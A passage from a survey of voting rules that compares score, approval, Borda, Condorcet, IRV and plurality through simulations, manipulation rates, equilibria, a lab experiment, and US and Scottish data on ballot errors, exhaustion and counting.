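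Much of the later work comes from advocates. Warren Smith campaigns for score voting, under the name range voting. *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals* gives Smith's regrets for 2.2 million elections with 50 voters, five candidates and utilities based on two issues. Converted to VSE, they are:

| Rule | Honest voters | Strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 95% | 77% |
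| Borda | 90% | 52% |
| A Condorcet-consistent rule | 85% | 41% |
| Approval | 84% | 77% |
| IRV | 76% | 39% |
| Plurality | 62% | 39% |

Honest score voting falls short of 100 percent because each voter stretches their scores to fill the scale, even if they care little about the outcome. Strategic voters give only top and bottom scores, which turns score voting into approval voting. *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically* quotes the science writer William Poundstone as saying that score voting also came first in all 144 of Smith's simulations. Every rule did better with honest voters. Smith reports in *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters* that score voting keeps its lead when only some voters are strategic.

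The strategic column is questionable because its 39 percent for plurality and IRV is about what a majority vote between two randomly chosen options out of the five would achieve. That suggests Smith's strategic voters settle on frontrunners regardless of how good they are, whereas real frontrunners usually have a lot of support.

Jameson Quinn built a more elaborate simulator, which the Center for Election Science documents. Its voters fall into clusters on each group of issues, so two people may agree about the economy and disagree about foreign policy. Quinn sorted the simulated elections into types. In almost half, the Condorcet winner has the most first choices, and any sensible rule elects that candidate. About 9 percent are a *center squeeze*, where the Condorcet winner comes third in first choices among the three leading candidates, as Begich did in Alaska. Sorting helps because a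 different model of the electorate mostly changes how common each type is, and has less effect on how a rule performs within a type.

Quinn's results favored STAR voting, in which voters score candidates from 0 to 5 and the same ballots then decide a runoff between the two with the highest totals. Equal Vote Coalition's *STAR Voting and Ranked Choice* gives Quinn's range for STAR as 91 to 98 percent. The coalition campaigns for STAR. According to its *Election Accuracy*, Quinn joined its board in 2020, three years after publishing the simulations.

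Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, refined the model and ran 10,000 electorates with six candidates and 5,001 voters each. STAR and a Condorcet-consistent version of maximin had the highest VSE. Results were broadly similar when they varied the number of candidates, the accuracy of the polls and the model of the electorate. Wolk is the coalition's executive director. In the team's defense, they published their code, maximin is not the rule they promote, and they say Quinn had hoped to find support for a different family of rules.

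Their results on strategic voting contradict Smith's. Their strategic voters estimate each candidate's chances from an approval poll with a typical error of five percentage points. Under every rule where voting this way benefited those who did it, it also raised VSE. So whether strategic voting hurts a group depends heavily on what the strategic voters know.

### Utilities from surveys

Green-Armytage and colleagues took their utilities from people. Since 1977 the German *Politbarometer* survey has asked respondents to rate politicians on a numerical scale. Treating these ratings as utilities, they formed every possible three-candidate contest within each of 610 surveys, 126,637 in all, and applied 54 rules. They report the share of contests in which the candidate with the highest total rating wins:

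- score voting with the original ratings, 100 percent, which is true by construction;
- score voting after stretching each voter's ratings to the full scale, 95.5 percent;
- Borda and approval, both 95.4 percent;
- maximin, 95.2 percent;
- IRV, 94.5 percent;
- plurality, 90.3 percent;
- Random Dictatorship, 51.8 percent.

Random Dictatorship has a far better worst-case distortion than plurality but does much worse on ordinary electorates. A group that expects an ordinary electorate should probably give average performance more weight than the worst case.

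Most of the other differences are tiny because nearly every contest has a Condorcet winner and, with only three candidates, the rules have few ways to pick different winners.

Zhang, Killewald and colleagues (2025) simulated more than half a million US Senate elections from American National Election Studies data for *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, published by the research firm Mathematica. They compared eight rules on resistance to spoilers and on how centrist, representative and majority-preferred the winners were. Condorcet rules did clearly better than the others and differed little from one another, while plurality and IRV came last on every measure. Part of the Condorcet rules' advantage is by design, because they are meant to elect majority-preferred candidates, which was one of the measures. The model also leaves out strategy by voters and candidates.

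### Adding up different people's utilities

All these scores assume that one person's utility can be added to another's. Suppose two voters each get a utility of 0.52 from x and 0.48 from y, and a third gets 0 from x and 1 from y. The totals are 1.04 for x and 1.96 for y, so y is the best option. If the researcher first rescales each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1, the totals become 2 for x and 1 for y, so x is the best option. The researcher can't learn which totals are right by observing the voters' choices between x and y.

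Rescaling voters' utilities to a common range gives everyone equal weight but ignores that some people care more. Majority vote between two options scored 82 percent in Weber's study because he didn't rescale, and 100 percent in Merrill's because he did. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Voting* (2026) also equalizes voters' inputs, to get around the problem of comparing utilities between people. Equal weight is a reasonable principle for an election, but choosing it is a decision about fairness that can't be checked against data. Surveys have the same comparison problem, and Green-Armytage and colleagues say they don't know how far one respondent's rating means the same as another's.

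The Center for Election Science also lists things VSE cannot measure, including a rule's complexity and its effect on campaigns and on who runs.

### Which rankings hold up

The firmest result in the literature is that plurality comes last among the familiar rules when voters are sincere. Merrill, Smith, and Green-Armytage and colleagues all found this in simulations, despite using different models and measures.

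IRV beats plurality and trails both Borda and the Condorcet rules in these studies too. In 2025 Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit found the same groups at the top and bottom when they tested 36 rules in spatial models. The size of IRV's disadvantage is much less certain. IRV trails the Condorcet rule by nine points of VSE in Smith's table, but maximin by less than one percentage point in the German surveys.

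Whether Borda does better than the Condorcet rules depends on the source of the voters' preferences. Green-Armytage and colleagues repeated their analysis with American survey data, impartial culture, impartial anonymous culture, and spatial models with one and eight dimensions. A scoring rule was the best of the ranked rules, or tied for best, in five of their six sources, but in the one-dimensional model every scoring rule did worse than every Condorcet rule. They think one dimension suits choices such as how much to spend on a project, but not choices between candidates, because it implies that only the two outermost candidates are ever anybody's last choice.

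Score voting's lead also depends on how people vote. When ballots report utilities exactly, score voting always elects the candidate with the highest total utility, but its lead over Borda shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point when voters stretch their ratings. In Smith's table, score voting beats every ranked rule when voters are strategic under both, but score voting with strategic voters loses to Borda and the Condorcet rule with honest voters. Anyone choosing a rule on this evidence has to judge whether people would vote equally strategically under each one.

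### Do Condorcet rules elect more moderate winners?

In polarized countries, reformers care about whether a rule elects people near the *median voter*, who has half the electorate on each side. In the nine-voter example, IRV eliminates B, the option nearest the median. *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) studies this problem with one candidate at the median and a partisan on each side. The moderate beats either rival one-to-one, so under IRV the moderate wins if they survive the first round. If voters are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the partisans stand at −0.6 and 0.6, the moderate gets 30 percent of first choices and is eliminated. With partisans at −0.8 and 0.8, the moderate gets 40 percent and wins. More extreme partisans therefore help the moderate, but the moderate usually loses support when voters near the center also move outward.

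Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, simulated elections using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. For each state, they placed 100,000 voters on a line according to how strongly they identified with a party. They then picked four voters at random as candidates, had everyone rank the four by distance, and repeated this 100,000 times. In most states, IRV winners were much farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners were, and the gap was largest in polarized states. Foley has also advocated Condorcet voting, together with Maskin.

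McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a survey question about ideology and less idealized voters in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*. In their main model of incomplete ballots, voters rank only candidates within a certain distance of themselves. The researchers set this distance so that about a third of voters rank just one candidate, as in real American elections. The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter, on a line of length 1, for polarized electorates with four candidates.

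| Voters | IRV | Condorcet | IRV winner farther by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank everyone, always vote, know every position | 0.142 | 0.101 | 40.6% |
| Leave distant candidates unranked | 0.148 | 0.144 | 2.8% |
| Also sometimes abstain and misjudge positions | 0.183 | 0.173 | 5.8% |

The gap closes because the Condorcet winners become less moderate, while the IRV winners barely move when incomplete ballots are the only change. In the nine-voter example, suppose the voters at 10 and 15 rank only A, and those at 85 and 90 rank only C. The voters at 85 and 90 no longer count for B against A, so A beats B by 4 to 3 and becomes the Condorcet winner. A still wins under IRV. Bucklin adds second choices, then third choices, until some candidate has a majority. Both Bucklin and Borda often elected more moderate winners than Condorcet methods or IRV did.

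The size of this effect depends on which voters leave their ballots incomplete. When McCune and colleagues picked the same share of voters at random to do so, more of the gap remained. They don't know which version is closer to the truth, and say that other realistic models might restore the original result. In Alaska, 36 percent of Palin's voters ranked nobody else, about the rate in the model, and Begich was still the Condorcet winner.

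Recorded elections cast doubt on both sets of simulations. In one of McCune and colleagues' scenarios for Michigan, IRV and the Condorcet rule choose different winners about 35 percent of the time, but Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, report that the two agree in over 99 percent of real ranked-choice elections. Four citizens drawn at random probably don't resemble a real field, which often has one or two strong candidates. But some moderates may not run because they expect to be squeezed out, and recorded ballots can't show this.

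Candidates can also change their platforms. *Politics Transformed?* analyzes a model in which they either mobilize core supporters or court undecided voters. In this model, ranked-choice voting pushes their platforms farther apart than plurality does when voters are disengaged, party loyalties are strong and one candidate has a larger core of supporters.

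## Strategic voting: manipulation rates and equilibrium outcomes

Most of the simulations and recounts so far treat ballots as honest. But no ordinary voting rule is immune to misreporting, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, so a group needs to know how often voters could gain by misreporting their preferences, how easily they would notice the opportunity, and who wins when many of them try.

### Compromising and burying

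Suppose five voters have the ranking ABC, four have BAC and two have CBA. B is the Condorcet winner, beating A 6–5 and C 9–2. Under plurality, A wins with five votes, but C's two supporters can elect B by voting for B instead. This tactic is called *compromising*: the voter gives up a favorite to stop someone worse from winning.

Under maximin, B wins if everyone votes honestly, but A's five supporters can elect A by ranking B last. C then beats B 7–4, which creates a cycle in which A's one-vote loss to B is the smallest defeat. Ranking a favorite's closest rival below a candidate the voter likes less is called *burying*.

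Neither tactic works here under IRV, which eliminates C and elects B 6–5. IRV ignores the lower rankings on a ballot until it has eliminated the candidates ranked above them, so burying a rival doesn't help. Compromising can still work in other elections, as it would have for some of Palin's voters in Alaska. Green-Armytage and colleagues think successful burying probably makes voters as a whole worse off, whereas compromising can make them better or worse off.

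### How often a group could gain

The *coalitional manipulation rate* is the share of profiles in which some group of voters could get a result they all prefer by misreporting their preferences while everyone else votes honestly. Green-Armytage and colleagues calculated this rate for their three-candidate contests from the German surveys.

| Rule | Contests a group could manipulate |
|---|---|
| IRV | 2.0% |
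| Maximin | 15.4% |
| Plurality | 22.5% |
| Approval | 28.1% |
| Score voting, ratings stretched to the full scale | 29.7% |
| Borda | 37.7% |
| Score voting, original ratings | 81.9% |

The approval figure assumes that honest voters approve every candidate they consider at least average. A hybrid that elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and the IRV winner otherwise, has the same 2.0 percent manipulation rate as IRV. The hybrid still violates monotonicity in some cycles and, by Moulin's theorem, also violates participation.

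*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) explains IRV's low manipulation rate with a simple model. Each voter holds the same fixed ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking at random. The candidate at the top of the fixed ranking is the favorite, F, and a higher θ gives F a stronger advantage. At θ = 0 the model is impartial culture.

With m candidates, F expects a share θ + (1−θ)/m of first choices. Half of the random voters, or (1−θ)/2 of the electorate, prefer any given rival to F. Under plurality they can all vote for that rival, who wins if

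(1−θ)/2 > θ + (1−θ)/m, which means θ < (m−2)/(3m−2).

For five candidates the threshold is 3/13, or about 23 percent. In a large electorate the actual shares are very close to the expected ones, so below the threshold some group can almost always manipulate the result, and above it this is almost never possible.

To defeat F under IRV, a group has to push F into last place while its own candidate is still in the race. When k candidates remain, a share θ + (1−θ)/k of the electorate ranks F first among them. These voters all prefer F to the group's candidate, so none of them would join the group. Their share is above the average of 1/k, so F can't be last. Any positive θ therefore protects F, and the threshold is zero.

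Maximin falls in between. A group that backs D can't increase the share of voters who rank D above F, which is already (1−θ)/2. It can only bury F below a third candidate, E. Against E, F then keeps only the voters who honestly rank F above both D and E, a share of θ + (1−θ)/3. Burying fails if this share is more than (1−θ)/2, which happens when θ is above 1/7, however many candidates there are. Copeland is easier to manipulate because it counts only wins and losses. The group needs only to turn F's win over E into a narrow loss, which it can do while θ is below 1/4.

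In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) works out the thresholds for the other standard ranking-based rules. A lower threshold means the rule is more resistant to manipulation.

| Rule | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | Limit with many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-round runoff | 0 | 1/11 | 1/5 |
| Maximin, Schulze, ranked pairs | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
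| Kemeny | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| Plurality | 1/7 | 3/13 | 1/3 |
| Copeland | depends on tie-breaking | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Borda | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

Durand tested these predictions on two collections of preferences with 3 to 11 options. One has 11,215 profiles derived from Netflix users' film ratings, and the other has 10,044 derived from political elections in the records of FairVote, an American group that campaigns for IRV. With five candidates, ranking the rules by manipulation rate gave nearly the same order as ranking them by threshold in both collections, except for Bucklin and Coombs (which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places). Maximin, Schulze and ranked pairs had nearly identical rates. IRV's rate stayed below 12 percent on the Netflix data for every number of candidates and was about 4 percent overall in both collections.

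The samples are smaller than they look because Durand made the profiles by slightly altering 2,243 original sets of film ratings and only 162 elections. Durand also filled in incomplete election ballots at random. But the film and election results agree, with no parameters adjusted to fit either, which is good evidence for the ranking of the rules.

IRV's resistance to manipulation depends on there being a favorite. In *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) calculated how often a coalition could manipulate IRV in large electorates under impartial culture, where every ranking is equally likely. The rate is 17 percent with three candidates, 50 percent with five and 88 percent with ten. The two-round runoff reaches 100 percent with four candidates, and maximin and Borda reach it with three. A committee choosing among ten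 evenly matched proposals shouldn't expect IRV to prevent manipulation.

### What a voter can expect to gain

A profile counts as manipulable even if manipulating it would take 100,000 voters who all know how everyone else will vote. De Panafieu and colleagues therefore interpret the rate as a measure of regret after the election, meaning how often some group of honest voters will see from the results that other ballots would have served them better. That regret can damage trust in a rule even if nobody could have acted on it in time.

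Small groups can rarely change the result of a large election. Lirong Xia showed in 2023 that, for many rules under impartial culture, the chance that a group of fixed size can do so is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. In an electorate 100 times larger, the same group has about a tenth of the chance.

Working out which insincere ballots would help can also be hard. Deciding whether a group can manipulate an IRV election is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. But the running time of the best exact method grows with the number of voters and the number of possible rankings, and five candidates have only 120 rankings. Computational difficulty therefore protects elections with many candidates from manipulation far better than elections with five.

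Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki asked instead how much a voter with imperfect information can expect to gain by voting strategically. They summarize the study in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* on The Journal of Politics Blog. Using the preferences of about 220,000 people from 160 election surveys, they compared each person's expected utility from an honest ballot with that from the best possible ballot, under various assumptions about how well people can predict the result and how many others vote strategically.

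When voters' predictions were fairly precise and few others voted strategically, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times as large under plurality as under IRV. The gap widened when predictions were less precise and more people voted strategically. But when predictions were precise and everyone else voted honestly, a larger share of voters could gain under IRV than under plurality, though each gained less. Advocates who tell voters it is always safe to rank their favorite first under IRV therefore overstate the case.

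Baltz (2022), in *The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an Instant Runoff Voting election*, found that a single vote is about as likely to change the winner under IRV as under plurality, and took this to suggest that IRV doesn't change the incentive to vote strategically. I think this conclusion goes too far, because a vote can be decisive even when the honest ballot is the best one. The incentive to vote strategically depends on how much better an insincere ballot would do, which Eggers and Nowacki measured directly.

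### When everybody votes strategically

Manipulation rates describe cases where one group misreports while everyone else votes honestly. Game theorists look instead for an *equilibrium*, a set of ballots in which no voter can gain by changing only their own ballot. Under plurality, this definition alone allows almost any candidate to win. If eleven voters all vote for the same candidate, none of them can change the result by switching their vote, so their ballots are an equilibrium even if all eleven rank that candidate last.

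In 1993 Roger Myerson and Robert Weber narrowed the set of possible equilibria by adding voters' beliefs about close races. A single ballot can change the winner only if two candidates are nearly tied for first place, so each voter considers how likely a near-tie is for each pair. A near-tie between the two frontrunners is much more likely than one involving a candidate who is far behind. In a Myerson-Weber equilibrium, the ballots people cast based on these beliefs produce the frontrunners they expected.

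An example with eleven voters shows how this can go wrong under plurality. Five rank the candidates YXZ, four XZY and two ZXY. X is the Condorcet winner, beating Y 6–5 and Z 9–2. Suppose early polls suggest a race between Y and Z. The four supporters of X expect X to lose, so they vote for Z to stop Y. Z wins with six votes to Y's five, and X gets none, although nine of the eleven voters prefer X to Z. This result matches the polls, and a single X supporter who went back to X would only create a tie between Y and Z.

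Under approval voting, voters can support Z without abandoning X. Jean-François Laslier studied strategic approval voting in a large electorate where a few votes are recorded wrongly, and found that the best ballot follows the *leader rule*. The voter approves every candidate they prefer to the expected leader, and also approves the leader if they prefer the leader to the main challenger. If voters start from the same misleading polls and follow this rule, X immediately takes the lead.

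| Expected leader, then challenger | Approvals for X, Y, Z |
|---|---|
| Z, then Y | 9, 5, 6 |
| X, then Z | 9, 5, 2 |
| X, then Y | 6, 5, 2 |

The results in the last row match the expectations voters acted on, so voting settles there. Laslier proved that, in general, if voting settles with a clear leader and a clear challenger, the leader is the Condorcet winner. This holds because the leader's approvals come from exactly the voters who prefer the leader to the challenger, and the challenger's come from exactly those who prefer the challenger. The leader has more approvals, so the leader beats the challenger. Any other candidate's approvals come from exactly the voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. That candidate has fewer approvals than the challenger, so the leader beats that candidate too.

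Durand, Macé and Núñez (2021) simulated election campaigns in which voters responded to a series of polls. Approval voting always ended up electing the Condorcet winner, whereas the plurality winner depended heavily on the first polls. Approval voting kept its advantage when only some voters were strategic.

Approval voting also has bad equilibria. In the same example, suppose X's supporters approve X and Z, and everyone else approves only their favorite. Z wins with six approvals to Y's five and X's four, and no voter can improve the result alone. This equilibrium is fragile, because three of Y's supporters could elect X by also approving X, and they would do so under the leader rule.

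A problem that is harder to fix arises when a majority divides between two similar candidates. Suppose 30 voters rank the candidates ABC, 30 rank them BAC and 40 approve only C. If the first two groups approve both A and B, those candidates tie at 60, and each group is tempted to approve only its favorite. If both groups do so, C wins with 40 approvals to 30 each for A and B, and no single voter can change the result. This is sometimes called the Burr dilemma, after the 1800 Electoral College tie between Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr.

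Laslier's theorem also gives no guarantee when majority preferences form a cycle, because voting then never settles with a clear leader. Matías Núñez found that a Condorcet winner can lose under strategic approval voting in a model where the number of voters is random.

Computer scientists measure such losses by the *price of anarchy*, the quality of the best option divided by the quality of the winner in the worst equilibrium. If quality in the eleven-voter example is the honest Borda score, X has 15 points and Z has 8, so plurality's bad equilibrium gives a ratio of nearly 1.9. If we include every equilibrium, the ratio under plurality has no upper limit, because everyone might vote for a candidate they all rank last.

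In 2013 Simina Brânzei and colleagues limited the comparison to equilibria that voters reach by starting from honest ballots and changing them one at a time. Measuring quality by each rule's own scores, they found that plurality did very well and Borda very badly. In the example, honest plurality ballots elect Y, but X wins after Z's two supporters switch to X. Plurality's result therefore depends on where voters start, which makes early polls and past results influential.

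### Approval and plurality in the laboratory

*Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer, 2013) tested the two rules on 432 students in Bonn. The students voted in groups of twelve on red, blue and gray for 100 rounds, while a computer cast seven or nine votes for gray. Each round the computer secretly picked a red or a blue jar and showed each student a ball, which in the basic version matched the jar's color two times out of three. Everyone earned 200 cents if the jar's color won, 110 if the other color won, and 20 if gray won. The students therefore wanted to combine what they knew without splitting their votes and letting gray win.

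Six groups played each version of the game. The table gives the average payoff in cents over the last 50 rounds.

| Version | Plurality | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 votes for gray | 138.5 | 184.0 |
| 9 votes for gray | 147.8 | 169.0 |
| 7 votes for gray, blue jar easier to recognize | 172.0 | 192.5 |

Under plurality with seven votes for gray, students voted for the color of their own ball 91 percent of the time. With nine votes for gray, voting this way would let gray win more than 71 percent of the time. All six groups eventually learned to vote for one color regardless of their own balls, which kept gray from winning but ignored the information the balls provided. The groups took between 21 and 83 rounds before that color won reliably, and their average payoff over the first 50 rounds was only 101 cents.

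Under approval voting, students in the last 50 rounds approved both red and blue on 24 percent of ballots when gray had seven votes and 52 percent when it had nine. In the equilibrium where everyone follows the same strategy, the rates would be 36 and 70 percent. Some students always approved both colors, while others always approved only one. Students made mistakes on 4 to 5 percent of ballots, compared with 9 to 11 percent under plurality, even though approval voting gave them more options.

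The experiment removed the main difficulty for approval voting, because every student wanted the same color to win. In a real divided majority, the two halves want different winners, so each has a reason to withhold approval from the other's candidate. The computer's votes for gray also never changed, whereas a real minority could change its votes in response. The results are therefore strong evidence that approval voting helps a group with shared goals, such as a committee looking for the best proposal, but weaker evidence about contests between rival parties.

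### Why axioms may not describe the outcome

An axiom such as Condorcet-consistency relates the winner to the ballots. If the ballots are strategic, the winner may violate the axiom when judged by voters' true preferences. In the first example of this section, A's five supporters elected A under maximin by ranking B last. If B's four supporters anticipate this and rank A last, C beats B 7–4 and A 6–5. Every Condorcet-consistent rule must then elect C, even though nine of the eleven voters actually like C least.

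Approval voting, by contrast, can miss the Condorcet winner when voters are honest, but it elects that candidate whenever voters follow the leader rule and voting settles. Its manipulation rate of 28 percent in the German surveys is therefore not entirely a fault, because some of that manipulation would elect the Condorcet winner. Under plurality, too, compromising often corrects a bad result.

Real voters fall somewhere between honest and fully strategic. Electowiki's *Tactical voting* reports an experiment by Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson that made strategic voting easy, but only 20 to 40 percent of the voters voted strategically. The students in Bonn, who had 100 rounds of practice that no electorate gets, moved in the direction that theory predicted but, under approval voting, did not go as far as it predicted.

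A rule is a safer choice if its results are acceptable whether voters are honest or fully strategic. IRV's results should change less than most because honest voters seldom regret their ballots, but for the same reason, strategic voting should seldom correct its failures to elect a compromise candidate. Borda depends most on honesty, so it suits groups whose members have little reason to bury each other's favorites and is a poor choice for rivals who know each other's rankings.

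## Ballot errors, noise and the ease of voting and counting

Voters also misreport their preferences by accident, and officials sometimes miscount the ballots. Defenders of plurality argue that its simplicity prevents both kinds of error. Simplicity can mean that ballots are easy to mark, that votes are easy to count and check, or that results are easy to explain. Approval ballots are easy to mark and count, though voters may find it hard to decide whether to approve a second choice. IRV can be explained in two sentences, but counting the votes takes a lot of work.

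### Marking a ranked ballot

An American ranked ballot is usually a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. A voter can give two candidates the same rank (an *overvote*), leave a rank blank and use a later one (a *skip*), or give one candidate several ranks (an *overrank*). Of these errors, only an overvote is possible on a single-choice ballot.

Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley checked 3 million American ballots for all three mistakes. In a typical ranked contest, 4.8 percent of voters made at least one, according to Ballotpedia's *Academic studies on ranked-choice voting (RCV)*. Officials rejected only about one mismarked ballot in ten, according to Pettigrew and Radley's own account, available as NBC News Clone's *Ranked choice ballots give voters more options*. New York, for example, ignores skips and overranks and moves on to the next valid choice. Las Vegas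 Review-Journal's *Study* reports that 0.35 percent of ballots were rejected in the first round and 0.53 percent by the last. That is still about ten times the rate in single-choice contests.

In Scotland, too, officials reject a larger share of ranked ballots than of single-cross ballots. Council elections use ranked ballots, and officials rejected 1.85 percent of them in 2022. STV News' *Too many ballots spoiled in local elections 'due to voter confusion'* reports that 64 percent of the rejected ballots had more than one first preference, often because voters had marked several crosses. The Scottish Parliament's regional ballot asks for a single cross. In May 2026, officials rejected 0.2 percent of these ballots in one region, according to City of Edinburgh Council's *Declaration of Regional Result* (2026), and about 0.3 percent in another, according to Dumfries and Galloway Council's *Scottish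 Parliament election results*. Switching between crosses and numbers probably causes some of the errors in council elections.

Defenders of ranked ballots dispute the American comparison. In San Francisco in June 2018, the single-choice race for governor had seven times as many overvotes as the ranked race for mayor, according to DemocracySOS's *Shaky political science*. A long list of candidates can evidently confuse voters on any kind of ballot. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates* argues that researchers should weigh errors against the extra votes that count because of ranked ballots. Both objections have merit, and the relevant figure for lost votes is about half a percent rather than 4.8 percent.

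In New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary, 3.9 percent of voters mismarked their ballots. The rate was 3 percentage points higher in precincts where nearly all voters were Black than in those with almost no Black voters, and 4.4 points higher in predominantly Hispanic precincts than in those with very few Hispanic voters. It was 3.3 points lower where nearly everyone had a bachelor's degree than where almost nobody did. These figures compare precincts because ballot records do not identify voters. Cormack (2023), in *More Choices, More Problems?*, found that overvotes in that primary were also more common in poorer and less educated districts.

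Voters make fewer ballot errors with experience. *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026) repeats the analysis for New York's 2025 primary and finds far fewer void ballots, though less educated districts still had more of them than others. Learning has been slower in Scotland, where the rejection rate fell only from 1.96 to 1.85 percent between 2017 and 2022, and one Glasgow ward still had a rate of 5.64 percent.

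### When a ballot runs out of choices

Ballots that drop out of an IRV count before the end are called *exhausted*. Unlike an overvote, this need not involve a mistake.

New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary had 13 candidates and let voters rank five. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) reproduces the official count, in which Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by 404,513 votes to 397,316. Another 140,202 ballots, 15 percent of the total, were inactive by the final round, nearly all of them exhausted. If each of those voters had preferred one of the two finalists, Garcia would have needed about 53 percent of them to win. The study also filled in exhausted ballots in 110 American contests, using several models of voters' preferences, and found the winner very unlikely to change in 107 of them.

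Plurality would have ignored more of these voters' preferences. About 468,000 of them put someone other than Adams or Garcia first, and nearly 328,000 of those ballots eventually counted for one of the two. Under plurality, none would have, although some of these voters would probably have voted for a frontrunner instead. FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting in New York City's 2025 Primaries* (2025) counts 243,808 such transfers to finalists across the city's 2025 primaries. Exhaustion is therefore a weak argument for plurality and a better one for letting voters rank more candidates or for holding a separate runoff, in which those who turn out can choose again. Nolan McCarty found that exhaustion was substantially more common in electorates with many racial and ethnic minority voters, so a short ballot may reduce their influence most.

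Exhaustion matters less when an election fills several seats. McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, found that 27.9 percent of ballots were exhausted by the end of 1,070 Scottish counts, but these accounted for 7.1 percent of the total vote weight because many had already helped elect someone. Filling in the partial ballots in proportion to the fuller ones changed 3.5 percent of seats.

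### Deciding what a ballot means

Election offices interpret the same mistakes differently. Suppose a ballot ranks A first, both B and C second, and D third. McCune (2023) explains in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* that Alameda County in California counts this ballot only for A. Minneapolis ignores the overvote and passes the ballot to D if A is eliminated.

This choice can decide a close race. In 2021 the two finalists for a city council seat in Portland, Maine, tied at 8,529 votes each. McCune found that Brandon Mazer would have won by 8,552 to 8,539 under Minneapolis's method. Roberto Rodriguez took the seat after a hand recount.

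Alaska ignores repeated rankings for the same candidate and stops counting a ballot after two consecutive blank ranks. One voter in 2022 ranked Nick Begich first, second and third, and Sarah Palin fourth. If the ignored repeats count as blanks, the ballot becomes inactive when Begich is eliminated. Otherwise it passes to Palin. In *Counting by the Book*, Horowitz (2026) wrote the second interpretation in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and compared it with a program that reproduces Alaska's published results. Across 115 contests, the two programs treated 75 ballots differently but produced the same winner in every contest.

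### Counting and checking the votes

Under plurality, approval voting or the Borda count, each precinct can send one total per candidate to a central office, which adds them up. Condorcet rules such as Copeland, maximin, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze need a table of how many voters prefer each candidate to each other candidate. With 13 candidates, the table has 156 numbers, which can also be added across precincts.

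IRV is different because a precinct cannot transfer a ballot until it knows which candidate has been eliminated citywide. Precincts could instead report how many voters cast each ranking, but with 13 candidates and five ranks there are 173,485 possible rankings. In practice, officials usually collect every ballot record in one place or have precincts count again after each elimination.

This can slow the result, but other things delay it too. The Nation's *New York's Election Mess Is Not the Fault of Ranked-Choice Voting* reported that New York City still had no clear winner more than a week after its 2021 primary. Part of the delay came from postal ballots, because the voters who sent them had time to correct errors.

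New York's first published ranked count included about 135,000 test ballots that a staff member had forgotten to clear, according to IVN (2025). The Adams campaign exposed the error by pointing out that the total was more than 100,000 votes higher than on election night, and the Board of Elections withdrew the count that evening. The mistake could have happened under any rule that used the same software.

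The error in Oakland's 2022 school board election was harder to find. The software should have moved up the next choice on ballots with a blank or write-in first rank, but the county had chosen the wrong setting, so 235 ballots did not count when they should have. Mike Hutchinson fell behind Pecolia Manigo and was eliminated first, and Nick Resnick then beat Manigo. In the correct count, Manigo is eliminated and Hutchinson beats Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165. According to an opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation opposing ranked-choice voting, outside experts told the county about the error nearly two months after the election. Resnick resigned, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023.

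One safeguard is to have the counting software independently certified, as Scotland does for its council elections, according to the Electoral Management Board for Scotland's *eCount Overview Factsheet* (2023). Another is to publish an anonymous record of every ballot, as the county does for Oakland, which made it possible for outsiders to check the count there. Horowitz argues that officials should also publish a machine-checked proof that the winner follows from the ballots and the law. Such a proof would have exposed the wrong setting before the result was certified, but it cannot show that the scanner read the paper ballots correctly.

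Checking the paper ballots requires an audit. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials inspect a random sample of paper ballots and keep sampling until the chance of confirming a wrong winner is below a set limit. Smaller margins require larger samples. Under IRV, the margin that determines the sample size may be in an early round. Hutchinson beat Resnick by 256 votes in the final round but stayed ahead of Manigo by only 37 votes in the previous round. The audit would therefore need at least seven times as many ballots as the final margin alone would require.

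### How easily a small error changes the winner

In 2007 Ariel Procaccia, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gal Kaminka proposed a formal measure of a voting rule's robustness to noise. It is the probability that the winner stays the same when two neighbouring options, chosen at random, are swapped on a randomly chosen ballot, calculated for the profile where that probability is lowest. With m options, plurality's robustness is at least (m−2)/(m−1), because only a swap of the top two options can change the winner. For five options the bound is 75 percent.

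Borda and Copeland are much less robust to ballot errors than plurality. Suppose there are five options and one voter for each of the 120 possible rankings. All the options tie, and a fixed tie-break elects A. Under Borda or Copeland, if one voter swaps two neighbouring options, the option that moves up wins. A therefore still wins only if it is the one that moves up, which is true of 20 percent of possible swaps. Under plurality, A still wins after 80 percent of them.

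A worst case built on a perfect tie is a poor guide to ordinary elections, so it helps to measure robustness on a specific profile too. Another measure is the *margin of victory*, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner. The table gives both measures for the profile of 55 voters in which each rule elects a different option. Each ballot allows four swaps of neighbouring options, so the profile has 220 possible swaps.

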